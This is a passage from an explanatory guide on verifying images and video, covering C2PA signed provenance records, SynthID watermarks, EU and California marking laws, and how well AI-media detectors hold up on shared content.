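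The C2PA specification separates assertions that the signer makes from ones that it only gathers, such as information typed in by a person. The signer vouches only for the first group, so a camera maker that signs a photo isn't vouching for the photographer's caption.

The time-stamp is also easy to misread. It proves that the signature existed by a certain time, but not how long it had existed. A photographer in a network blackout can sign a picture offline and add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate has not expired. The capture time in the record may come from the camera's own clock, which the owner can set. Somebody could photograph a fire in March with the clock set to a day in April, then wait until that day to get the time-stamp.

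### Adding edits to the record

Cropping or brightening a picture changes its hash, so the camera's record no longer matches the file. The editing program writes and signs a new manifest that contains the new hash and a list of the edits. It also checks the camera's manifest, records the result, and keeps that manifest in the file as an *ingredient*. For a later step that doesn't change the picture, such as adding a missing time-stamp, the program adds a shorter *update manifest*.

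Someone who receives the cropped picture can confirm that the camera's signature on the old claim is valid, but she can't check the old hash without the original picture. Unless the photographer or agency can send it to her, she has to trust that the editing program checked the original and listed its edits honestly.

The following table traces an invented news photograph of the warehouse fire at the port.

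| Stage | What happens to the record | What someone with the file can check |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The camera signs the picture. | Which make of device signed it, and that nobody has changed the file since |
| Agency | An editor crops the picture, and the program adds a second manifest. | Who signed the cropped version, which edits the program listed, and whether the camera's claim is intact |
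| Broadcaster's picture library | The library software may damage or drop the record. | Possibly nothing |
| Website | The server resizes the picture, which often removes the record. | Nothing, unless the broadcaster signs the resized version |
| A reader's screenshot | The screenshot is a new file without the record. | Nothing |

The losses in the middle of the table are based on experience at CBC/Radio-Canada, the Canadian public broadcaster. Armstrong (2025) reports that records often lost information or failed verification after going through the broadcaster's library software or being put on the web. Staff also had to do much of the signing and checking by hand, and different verification tools did not show the same history.

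The broadcaster can sign the final version of a picture even if part of its earlier history is missing. The reader then has to trust the broadcaster instead of the camera. The signature adds little on the broadcaster's own website, where the reader already knows who published the picture. It would help much more on a copy that has passed between strangers, but by then the record has often been lost.

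### What a valid record proves

A valid record from a trusted signer shows that a particular device or organization signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA says that its records do not establish whether the information in them is true. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of the research, adds that checking a signature cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

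A signed picture, like any genuine photograph, can still show a staged scene or a fake image on a screen, or carry a false caption.

Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page describes a check that the camera captured a real three-dimensional subject and not a flat screen. This check doesn't detect staged scenes, because actors on a set are also three-dimensional.

A picture with a C2PA record may still be AI-generated. OpenAI and Google attach C2PA records to the pictures their AI tools generate, and these records state that AI made the picture. A reader who sees the Content Credentials symbol has to open the record to find out whether the picture is a photograph or AI-generated.

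A signature can still make a picture much stronger evidence. Suppose a real explosion at the port would have a 5% chance of producing a signed picture, because few phones sign their pictures, and that without an explosion there would be a 0.05% chance of somebody producing a signed fake. The likelihood ratio is 100. An editor who started with a 1% probability of an explosion would raise it to about 50%, compared with 5% after the unsigned video in the earlier example. Adding the harbor log, with its ratio of 20, would raise it to about 95%. These figures are invented, and the 0.05% assumes that signing cameras are hard to fool.

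### The Nikon flaw

On August 27, 2025, Nikon released an update that made the Z6III its first camera able to sign pictures under the C2PA standard. Eight days later, the company confirmed a fault. Adam Horshack, a photography forum user, had found a way to make the camera sign images it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) shows one of his demonstrations, an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, with a valid signature.

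Nikon suspended the service, which stopped more owners from installing certificates, but cameras that already had one could go on signing. According to heise online's *Photo news*, other checking sites also continued to accept the false pictures. In an email that Nikon Rumors reproduced, Nikon then told its customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

Revocation works only if the checking software looks up whether a certificate is still valid. The specification includes one status code for when software skips this step and another for when it can't reach the service that holds the answer. Revocation can also hurt honest owners. Under the standard, a record without a trusted time-stamp becomes invalid when its certificate is revoked, so a photographer whose genuine signed pictures from that fall lack one could lose her proof. *C2PA Adoption in 2026*, a blog post by the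 software company SoftwareSeni, reports that Nikon had still not restored its service in early 2026.

Horshack reported the flaw publicly. Someone who wanted to plant a false picture in a newspaper would have kept it secret, and a valid signature would have made the picture more convincing than an unsigned one.

The camera had put a valid signature on the wrong picture without anyone breaking the cryptography. That is a fault in one product, not necessarily in the standard. C2PA makes the same distinction and says its testing program is the remedy for badly built products. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found problems in the specification too. The team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, analyzed the standard's core protocols with formal methods, which prove mathematically what a protocol does and does not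 guarantee. They concluded that the standard fails to meet its own security goals, and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

That warning is right if relying on a record means accepting a picture without any other check. A newsroom can still use the record as a lead. If the record lists an agency and a time, an editor can call the agency and ask for the original. This check works even if the signature is worthless.

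### Cameras and phones that sign

The Leica M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA signing in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony released its system to press photographers and news editors in June 2025. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that Sony opened the system in December 2026 to individual photographers, who have to buy a license. Sony's system covers still pictures but not video, which limits its use in wars and disasters, where much of the disputed material is video. Google has built C2PA into the camera and photo editor of its Pixel phones.

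In September 2026, Apple announced its own approach, an iPhone 18 Pro feature called Reference Image. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. Each camera sensor creates its own private key in the factory and never releases it. In a special mode, the sensor signs the raw data before any software can alter it. The owner can later send this signed "digital negative" to Apple's servers, which check it, turn it into a viewable picture and add Apple's signature. The owner can still edit the ordinary copy, and Apple lets viewers compare it with the reference version.

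Apple's system also improves on an ordinary time-stamp by recording both an earliest and a latest possible time of capture, so it can expose an old picture with a new caption. Apple also looks for raw data that its sensors could not physically have produced, though Gregory notes that Apple does not say in its technical paper whether this analysis catches photographs of screens. Apple can revoke a single sensor without revoking everyone's certificates.

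The owner has to choose the special mode before taking the picture, and switching to it restarts the camera. A photojournalist on assignment can plan for that, but a passer-by who sees a missile coming probably won't, so the pictures investigators need most may be taken without the mode. Gizmodo's *Apple Launches Feature to Prove iPhone 18 Photos Are Not AI Generated* reports that the mode was unavailable in China at launch, and that owners in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

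### News organizations and platforms

The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada have started attaching C2PA records to material that they produce or verify, according to *Content Credentials*, an online encyclopedia article. Ukraine's public broadcaster has taken an interest in the standard because it needs to prove that its footage is real when the enemy dismisses it as AI-generated. The Japanese columnist 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, writes that people once expected C2PA to help them spot fakes, but that its main use is becoming to prove that real footage is real. The latest version of the standard covers live video, though Japanese broadcasters cannot yet send the records over the air.

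C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates, but few pictures on the web carry a record. IPTC's web crawler checks every image it collects, and by July 2026 it had found records in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. The share was 0.09% in May, but with so few images carrying records, a single publisher could account for the rise. The crawl measures how often a reader can find a record, but not how often records survive an upload, because it counts images that lost their record together with those that never had one.

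Social media platforms still commonly remove the records, as the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, admits. This is usually a side effect of compressing pictures to save space and bandwidth. Even platforms that have adopted Content Credentials may do it:

- LinkedIn shows an icon on pictures with a record, and users can click on it for a summary.
- TikTok uses the records to label AI-generated material.
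- ChatGPT appeared to remove a record when one user uploaded a picture that OpenAI's own tools had made. OpenAI's verification page could read the record in the same file. This was a single test.

Platforms also differ in which marks they read. In March 2026 the fact-checking outlet Indicator tested how well they labeled AI-generated pictures. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* reports that Instagram recognized some pictures from Meta's AI tool, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta uses an older kind of mark, which those three apparently do not check, so a picture can keep its mark and still appear without a label.

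One remedy is to store a copy of the record elsewhere and use the picture to find it. A program can look up the record from a hidden watermark or from a *fingerprint*, a code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture. C2PA calls these links *soft bindings* and does not allow them to replace the hash. A fingerprint that tolerates compression may also fail to register a small but important change, such as the removal of a weapon from someone's hand. The viewer therefore has to compare the picture she received with the preview image in the recovered record.

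*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that a record from a poorly protected device may look as trustworthy as one from a secure device, and notes that there is no guidance yet on how a certificate's security level should affect what viewers see. If some websites hide weak records and others display them, the same picture will look verified on one site and unverified on another. The paper recommends that tools display a record from an offline device, such as a camera, only when the record passes the most reliable checks.

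### Danger to anonymous witnesses

Someone who films police shooting at protesters wants the public to trust the video, but she doesn't want the police to find her. These aims conflict if the video's signed record contains her location, the time and her camera model. Even without those details, a signature unique to one device would let police link her pictures to each other and to a phone they had seized. Iranian guards were already searching phones at checkpoints in January 2026.

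WITNESS raised this danger early. It began developing its own tools for signing pictures about 15 years ago, after people falsely dismissed real footage from Syria. It also asked phone makers to build signing into every camera. It then joined C2PA and co-chaired its task force on threats and harms. WITNESS (2022) stresses the risks to human rights defenders and civic journalists in hostile countries. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists as a possible harm that C2PA records could be used to expand surveillance or infer criminal intent, and rates this risk as high on four of five measures.

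Use of the C2PA standard is voluntary. The standard also does not require a photographer's name, since the signer is normally a piece of hardware or software. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how the rules on personal identity moved into a separate specification. But one privacy protection has become weaker. An earlier version of C2PA's specification stated that creators would always control what their records include, while the 2026 version only "strongly" encourages manufacturers to give them that control.

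The second answer is *redaction*, which lets an editor's software delete an assertion from the old record, such as the location, when she makes a new version of a picture. The new claim has to show what type of information was removed. She cannot delete the list of edits or the hash of the picture, because readers need those to judge whether the file is intact.

The old claim still contains a hash of the deleted assertion. If the assertion held little besides a location, someone could recover the location by hashing possible addresses until one matched. Adding random data to an assertion before hashing it makes such guessing impractical, but the specification allows this without requiring it.

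Redaction protects a witness only if she can reach someone she trusts before the police reach her phone, because the original file still contains what was redacted. A camera that leaves the location out is safer. Gregory praises Apple's system because it does not rely on location. Every developed picture also carries the same Apple signature, so a published reference image does not reveal which phone took it.

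### Suspicion of unsigned pictures

Most people who witness a bombing will not own an iPhone 18 Pro or a recent Sony camera with a signing license. Their genuine pictures will have no provenance record, and viewers may trust the pictures less as a result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a record as evidence when present and "silent when absent", meaning that a missing record tells viewers nothing about whether a picture is genuine. That is nearly true today, but it will become less true if signing spreads, because fewer genuine pictures will lack a record.

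Suppose fakes never carry a record that traces them to a camera. The larger the share of genuine pictures from the same kind of source that carry one, the more a missing record should count against a picture. The last column is for a viewer who initially thought the picture had a 50% chance of being genuine.

| Genuine pictures with a record | Weight of a missing record | Chance that an unsigned picture is genuine |
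|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.002 to 1 against | 50% |
| 5% | 1.05 to 1 against | 49% |
| 50% | 2 to 1 against | 33% |
| 90% | 10 to 1 against | 9% |

At the level that IPTC measured, a missing record is almost no evidence that a picture is fake. If 90% of pictures from rich countries later carried a record, viewers there would learn to distrust pictures without one. They might then be just as suspicious of pictures from a town where only 5% of people have a phone that signs. They would give a genuine unsigned picture from that town a 9% chance of being real, when the right figure was 49%. Governments that wanted to deny an attack would have a reason to encourage this mistake.

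Even when signing is voluntary, witnesses who choose not to sign, or can't, may be at a disadvantage if editors, platforms or judges come to expect a signature. American rule-makers have already considered missing metadata as a possible ground for challenging a recording in court. Newsrooms could reduce the harm by asking witnesses with unsigned pictures for the original file and checking the place and time as they do now, instead of giving signed pictures priority.

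The app ProofMode, which grew out of work by WITNESS and its partner the Guardian Project, lets people record trustworthy pictures without waiting for manufacturers to build signing into their phones. But an app can sign only what the phone's camera software passes to it, so it gives weaker protection than a sensor that signs its own data. Building signing into every new phone, as WITNESS has long wanted, would eventually help far more people. In the meantime, each new phone that signs would make unsigned pictures from older phones look slightly more suspicious.

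## Watermarks in AI-generated media: SynthID and the laws on marking

Signed records are easily lost, so some makers of AI tools also put a *watermark* in what their systems produce. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture, video or sound itself, which can survive an upload that removes a signed record. The best-known watermark is SynthID, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2023. It helped investigators expose the false satellite picture of a radar station in Qatar.

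### How a program finds a mark that nobody can see

A simple, older kind of watermark shows how this is possible. Suppose a program has a secret pattern with a value of +1 or −1 for every pixel, and adds the pattern to the picture's brightness. On a scale of 0 to 255, nobody will notice a change of 1. To look for the mark, the program subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pattern's value at that pixel, and adds up the results. The positive and negative results mostly cancel in an unmarked picture, but in a marked one every pixel adds an extra 1 to the total, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 are both 1.

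A 512 by 512 picture has 262,144 pixels, so the mark adds 262,144 to the total. If brightness typically varies by 50 and the pixels vary independently, chance moves the total by about 50 × √262,144 = 25,600, so the mark moves it about ten times as far as chance does. If someone crops the picture to a quarter of its area, and the program can work out which quarter is left, the mark still moves the total about five times as far as chance does.

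The program then needs a threshold above which it reports a mark. For the cropped picture, the choice looks like this:

| Threshold, as a multiple of the chance variation | False alarms among unmarked pictures | Marks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 4.75 | 1 in 1 million | 36% |

A stronger mark would reduce both kinds of error, but people might start to see it.

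SynthID uses two neural networks in place of the fixed pattern, as Gowal, Bunel and colleagues explain in *SynthID-Image* (2025). An *encoder* adds the mark just after the AI system has made the picture, and a *decoder* looks for it later. The engineers train the two together to make as few mistakes as possible, subject to the condition

d(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

Here *x* is the original picture, *f*(*x*) is the marked copy, d measures how different they look to a person, and ε is the largest difference allowed. During training, the engineers also compress, rotate and otherwise alter the pictures so the networks learn marks that survive such changes. To test whether a mark was invisible, members of the team tried to pick out the marked picture in each pair. They wanted to be right only about half the time, as they would be by guessing.

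The engineers set the threshold afterwards, using pictures they know are marked or unmarked. They can also set the decoder to give no result when a score falls in between. The mark can carry a short message too, such as which company's model made the picture. SynthID marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately. According to PPC Land, Google's tool can therefore find a mark in ten seconds of sound and none in the pictures. That would help with a video like Netanyahu's, which combined real footage with an AI-generated voice, if the voice came from a company that uses SynthID.

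### How well marks survive

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They marked 10,000 photographs and altered them in 30 everyday ways, such as compressing them, applying filters or laying text over them. With the threshold set to give 0.1% false alarms, the decoder found 99.98% of the marks when the strength of the changes varied at random, and 99.72% when every change was as severe as the test allowed. The best of seven rival versions found 83.37% in the severe test. But this was Google's own test, and the public detector may behave differently. The public detector's documentation gives no accuracy rates, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

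An independent test found a lower detection rate for pictures from social media. For *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute collected 200 pictures that people had apparently made with OpenAI's newest image generator and posted on X in late April 2026. He ran them and 200 old photographs from Flickr through OpenAI's checking tool. The tool found SynthID marks in 36 of the pictures from X and none of the photographs from Flickr.

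All 36 marked pictures were posted on or after April 25, so OpenAI had probably started adding marks around then, more than three weeks before it announced them. The tool found marks in 36 of the 55 pictures posted from that day on, or 65%. Some of the other 19 may have been made earlier and posted late, and some may have lost their marks after they were made. A few may not have come from OpenAI, since nothing in the files proved their origin. X had removed the signed C2PA record from every picture, so the watermark was the only one of OpenAI's two signals that survived in any of them.

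The result for the photographs is encouraging but limited, because a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures would have a 13% chance of flagging none in a sample of 200.

Watermarks in text are much weaker because text has less room to hide a signal. In OpenAI's tests of its text watermark, the detector caught between 42% and 69% of marked passages, depending on the language, with a 1% false alarm rate. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found that SynthID's text version detected only 20% of marked texts and wrongly flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts, including a standard sentence from typing tests.

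A deliberate attack on the mark in a picture is more likely to remove it than cropping is. *MarkNull* (2026) tried several attacks on 20 pictures from Google's image generator. SynthID withstood a weaker attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise failure rate, and the researchers relied on Google's chatbot, Gemini, to check whether a mark remained. Still, a hoaxer needs only one attack that works. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible, and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. They also point out that Google can improve the decoder at any time but cannot change marks in pictures already online, so a weakness in an old mark may last for years.

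### Who uses SynthID, and which tool reads what

On May 19, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID to its images and released Verify, a public checking tool. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it extended the marks to audio on July 31. Google launched its SynthID Detector for journalists and researchers in 2025 and opened it to everyone on October 7, 2026.

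By then Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. In May the figures had been 100 billion and 60,000 years, so Google was marking well over 500 million images and videos a day.

| Tool | What it accepts | Whose SynthID marks it reads |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Images, video, audio | Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow |
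| Gemini app | Images, video, audio | Google only |
| OpenAI Verify | Images, audio, PDFs (for signed records only) | OpenAI only |

The detector requires users to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It also limits daily checks and forbids bulk checking by software, which could be a problem for a newsroom with hundreds of clips from a war. OpenAI lets fact-checkers and newsrooms apply for higher limits on automated checks.

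There is no universal check for AI watermarks. OpenAI's Shira Anderson made this point to the federal rules committee on October 15, saying that each company uses its own watermarking system, although Google's detector had by then been able to detect four companies' watermarks for eight days. Meta has a separate watermark and checker. Constantin reports that in July Reuters found the checker missed cropped versions of Meta's own AI pictures.

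### The officer and the bear cub

On September 30, 2026, an X account posted a video of a police officer freeing a bear cub from a concrete highway barrier after its mother had failed. Six days later, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) reported that Hive Moderation, a detector that does not rely on watermarks, gave a 92.7% probability that a nine-second clip was AI-generated. The fact-checkers also uploaded a thumbnail from the video to OpenAI Verify, which found a SynthID mark.

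Lead Stories concluded that someone had made the video with OpenAI's tools, but the mark does not quite show that. Verify does not check video, and OpenAI lists no watermark for video because it has discontinued Sora, its video generator. More probably, someone made a still picture with an OpenAI tool and animated it with another company's, and the mark survived in the image Lead Stories uploaded. Someone similarly animated a photograph of the bridge in Jiangsu.

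A real frame that someone had edited in ChatGPT would also carry a mark, so the mark is very good evidence that an OpenAI tool processed the thumbnail and somewhat weaker evidence that the rescue never happened. The Hive result makes an edited real video unlikely, and the two checks are enough for a clip of a bear cub. If the video had shown a police shooting, the checkers would also have needed to ask which police force was involved and whether anybody had called 911.

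A mark also cannot show that the event in a picture didn't happen. In January 2026, Google's tool helped reveal that a picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, flanked by US federal agents was AI-generated, but American forces really had captured him.

### When the tool gives the wrong answer

Later that month, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes asking Gemini three times whether the picture carried a SynthID mark. Gemini first answered that it did, then called the picture authentic without mentioning SynthID, and finally answered that Google's AI had not made it. Google could not explain why the answers differed.

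The reporters had better evidence that the picture was doctored. The Homeland Security secretary had posted a version of the same scene less than an hour earlier, and in it Levy Armstrong was calm. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, said she had not cried. The White House did not dispute that the picture was altered.

Some such errors come from the chatbot rather than the watermark. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found that when he uploaded two files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second, so a genuine photograph uploaded after an AI-generated picture was also reported as AI-generated. Google fixed the fault in July 2026. Files checked before then are worth rechecking, particularly those that were not the first in their chat.

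The standalone detector avoids that problem but has had others. Two weeks after it opened to everyone, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had described five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool. The politicians could have been mistaken, since their staff might have used an AI editor. But a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have to check about 5,000 genuine pictures, on average, to make five errors.

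Even a low false alarm rate would produce many errors, because people make about a million SynthID checks a day through Google's products. If half of those checks involved unmarked files, a rate of 0.1% would mean 500 false alarms a day.

### Genuine photographs that carry a mark

A mark shows that an AI tool processed a file, but not how much the tool changed. If a photographer asks an AI editor to remove a dust spot from a picture of a bombed house, the edited picture may carry the same mark as a picture generated entirely by AI. Google's detector gives the same result for both, and OpenAI warns that its results do not show how much its tools altered a file.

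This weakens the mark as evidence that a scene is false, and the effect grows as more people edit with AI. The following table assumes that 60% of fakes carry a readable mark and that the detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The last column is for a viewer who starts by thinking the scene is as likely to be fake as real. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Genuine photographs with a mark from AI editing | Weight of a mark | Chance that the scene is invented |
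|---|---|---|
| None | 600 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 5% | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| 20% | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The rate of AI editing is probably still low for pictures from war zones and much higher for politicians' publicity photographs. It may rise once Apple joins, depending on which of its editing features add marks. An investigator who finds a mark should ask for the unedited original and compare the two, because the mark doesn't matter if the edit only removed a dust spot.

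Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could exploit this by making a trivial change to it with an AI tool and circulating the marked copy. The detector would correctly flag that copy as AI-edited, but many viewers would conclude that the house was never bombed. The third leg somebody added to the Gaza photograph was at least a visible sign of tampering. The best defense is to find an earlier copy without the mark.

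A forger might also add a mark without using the company's AI. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that most watermarking systems use the same secret key to add marks and to find them, so anyone who obtains the detector itself can forge marks. This is a good reason for Google to run its detector on its own servers instead of letting people download it. Gowal and colleagues also train SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture, so that a mark can't simply be copied from one picture to another. They also suggest keeping a fingerprint of every picture the AI makes and accepting a mark only if the picture matches one. This would expose a forged mark on a photograph that had never been through the company's tools, but not a mark those tools had added during a trivial edit.

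### What a missing mark means

A missing mark is much weaker evidence than a detected one, because a hoaxer can use a model that adds no marks, or a file can lose its mark on the way to the viewer. In the Turing Institute's sample, 82% of the AI pictures and all of the photographs had no detectable mark. Finding no mark on a picture from that sample would therefore multiply the odds that it was genuine by only 1.2, raising a 50% probability to 55%.

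The factor depends on who might have made the fake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 90% of pranksters' pictures now carry a readable mark, because pranksters use popular apps and do not try to hide it, but only 5% of pictures from planned propaganda campaigns do. A viewer who was 50% sure that a picture was genuine should become about 91% sure after finding no mark if the only alternative is a prank, but only 51% sure if the alternative is propaganda. The fake robbery picture from the restaurant in Elyria was made a few months before OpenAI began to add SynthID. A similar picture made with ChatGPT today would probably carry a mark.

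### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating images, video, sound or text to mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, reliable and robust as far as is technically feasible. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July gave providers of systems on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

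The duty covers foreign companies that offer their systems in the EU, and it does not exempt open-source systems. It does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing or that leave the user's material substantially unchanged. That exception could keep marks off genuine photographs with trivial edits. But a company has to decide which edits are trivial, and a small change to a photograph, such as removing a gun, can reverse its meaning.

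The Act separately requires people who use these systems to disclose that a deepfake is artificial if they publish it in the course of their work, with lighter requirements for satire and art. Purely personal use is exempt, so the Act does not require someone to label a picture of an invented intruder before texting it to his parents.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies can meet the marking duty. OpenAI and several other large providers have signed it, and in October OpenAI began to watermark ChatGPT's text for users in the EU. The code does not require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words). This exemption is sensible because short texts rarely hold a detectable mark, but it covers most headlines and emergency alerts. The post that preceded the fall in share prices during the Pentagon hoax was also under this limit, at a single line of text.

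### Marking duties in California

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. A second law, AB 853, postponed the act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for other companies.

| From | Who is bound | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Makers of AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users | Hide a mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free checking tool |
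| January 1, 2027 | Social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Show users the provenance records that files carry, and not knowingly remove them |
| January 1, 2027 | Websites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer systems that do not add the required marks |
| January 1, 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in the state | Give owners the option of recording a file's origin |

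The hidden mark has to identify, directly or through a link, the company, the system and its version, and the time when the system made or altered the file, so a signal that only means "AI" would not be enough. Companies can combine a watermark with a signed record, as OpenAI does for images. The law does not cover text. Each violation costs a company $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation.

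The duty on platforms may help investigators more than the duty on AI companies, since the largest AI companies were already adding marks. Platforms still commonly strip signed records from both genuine pictures and fakes. The rule for download sites is meant to cover models that people run on their own computers, but it will not affect copies already downloaded or sites abroad that ignore California law. SB 942 exempts small AI companies, and neither SB 942 nor the EU's Act can make a hoaxer choose a system that adds marks.

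## Software that detects AI-generated media

If a file has no watermark or signed record, an investigator can still run it through a detector, which analyzes only the content. A good detector is often right nine times in ten on the kinds of fakes it was trained on, but many detectors do little better than chance on recent AI video that has been shared on social media.

### What a detector learns

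To build a detector, developers collect pictures or videos that they know to be real or fake and feed them to a neural network, which scores each one. They adjust the network until fakes get high scores and genuine items get low ones. They don't specify what it should look for, so it may rely on details a person would never notice, such as faint regularities in the texture of a generated picture or small jumps between video frames.

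*Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) reports that generators leave subtle traces that differ between models. A detector trained on one generator's traces may therefore miss another's. *RobustSora* (2025) tested several published detectors on newer videos, including clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 and the Chinese generator Kling, and found that their accuracy fell. Faulty installation is unlikely to explain the drop, because the same detectors had first reached 87% to 95% accuracy on older test videos.

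A network will also use any accidental difference between the real and fake items. If the fakes in a training set are less compressed than the genuine pictures, it can score well by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that results on GenImage, a test set of millions of pictures, depended partly on such differences in compression and resolution.

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shortcut in Skyra, a detector that receives video frames labeled with their times. Two versions of Skyra averaged 72% and 75% accuracy across a group of especially convincing fakes and a group of matching real clips. When the researchers replaced the time labels with frame numbers, both versions fell to 54%. Skyra had apparently relied heavily on the timing of the frames, which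 has nothing to do with what they show.

### What happens to a file on the way

Platforms compress videos by discarding fine detail, including many of the traces that detectors use. Shrinking a video averages neighboring pixels. Cropping leaves less material to examine and can change the scale of the detector's input. Filming a screen does the most damage because it adds the second camera's noise and compression to whatever survives from the original.

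Liang and colleagues measured some of these effects on clips of 150 real events and AI-generated versions of them. They tested Skyra and another detector, BusterX++, in five configurations.

| What the researchers did to the clips | Average share of fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| Re-encoded them, as a platform might | 30% |
| Re-encoded them and added a news-style badge | 14% |
| Re-encoded them and halved their width and height | 8% |
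| All of these, plus a lower frame rate | 1.4% |

After all four changes, the detectors classified nearly everything as real. The badge's effect is the most surprising, since it leaves almost all of the picture unchanged. A hoaxer who adds a fake broadcaster's logo to impress viewers may also get the clip past a detector.

### Shadows, straight lines and camera noise

Forensic examiners can also test a picture against the laws of optics, without training a network on fakes. In a simple camera with focal length *f*, a point at position (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) appears in the picture at (*fX*/*Z*, *fY*/*Z*). Follow a straight edge that starts there and runs in the direction (*a*, *b*, *c*). After a distance *t*, its horizontal position in the picture is

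*f*(*X* + *ta*) ÷ (*Z* + *tc*)

As *t* grows, this approaches *fa*/*c*, which doesn't depend on the starting point. Edges that are parallel in the real world and recede from the camera therefore converge toward one *vanishing point*. If the window ledges along a flat wall converge toward several different points, something is wrong with the picture.

Shadows allow a similar test. A line from any point on a shadow through the part of the object that cast it leads to the light source, so in a picture lit by a single lamp or the sun, all such lines should meet at one point or run parallel.

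Camera noise helps an examiner link a picture to a device. The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, so each sensor leaves a faint fixed pattern on everything it records. An examiner can extract the pattern from a few dozen pictures taken with one phone and look for it in a disputed picture. This method is more useful to a court, which can order someone to hand over the phone, than to a newsroom with an anonymous clip. Heavy compression can erase the pattern, and a picture that matches could still be a photo of a screen.

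These geometric tests do not become obsolete when a new generator appears, as learned detectors may, and an examiner can draw the lines on the picture for a judge to check. But many pictures have no long straight edges or clear shadows, and some lenses bend straight lines. The tests may also miss an AI alteration to part of a real photograph, because most of the photograph's geometry is still correct.

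### Tests on material that people really shared

Researchers usually report a detector's *AUC*, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 50%. AUC does not depend on the threshold the user sets for calling something fake.

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Most of these people used TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, or X. The files came from 88 websites and contained 52 languages. Seven people labeled the files by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, and discarded any they could not classify. The researchers then tested three open-source detectors for each kind of file, as well as 22 commercial models.

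| Type of file | Open-source detectors on older test sets (AUC) | The same detectors on the 2024 files (AUC) | Best commercial model on the 2024 files (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 87–96% | 50–63% | 78% |
| Audio | 99–100% | 43–58% | 89% |
| Images | 94–99% | 52–56% | 82% |

The commercial models came from companies including Hive, Reality Defender and Sensity, but contracts prevented the researchers from saying which did best. The audio result probably overstates accuracy, because some of the labels depended on commercial detectors. When the labelers could not trace a recording, they marked it as fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed.

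Retraining raised the best open-source video detector's AUC from 63% to 82% and its accuracy to 75%, close to the best commercial model's 78%. Commercial models' advantage may therefore come mostly from more recent training data. Even after retraining, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with background music, which forgers often add.

These files were probably harder than average, since people rarely ask for help with an obvious fake. But the researchers removed pictures and videos without realistic faces, so the results are little evidence of how well detectors work on images of burning ports or broken bridges. The researchers estimated that human analysts are at least 90% accurate because their labelers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the files they checked twice. This is weak evidence, since two labelers can agree and both be wrong.

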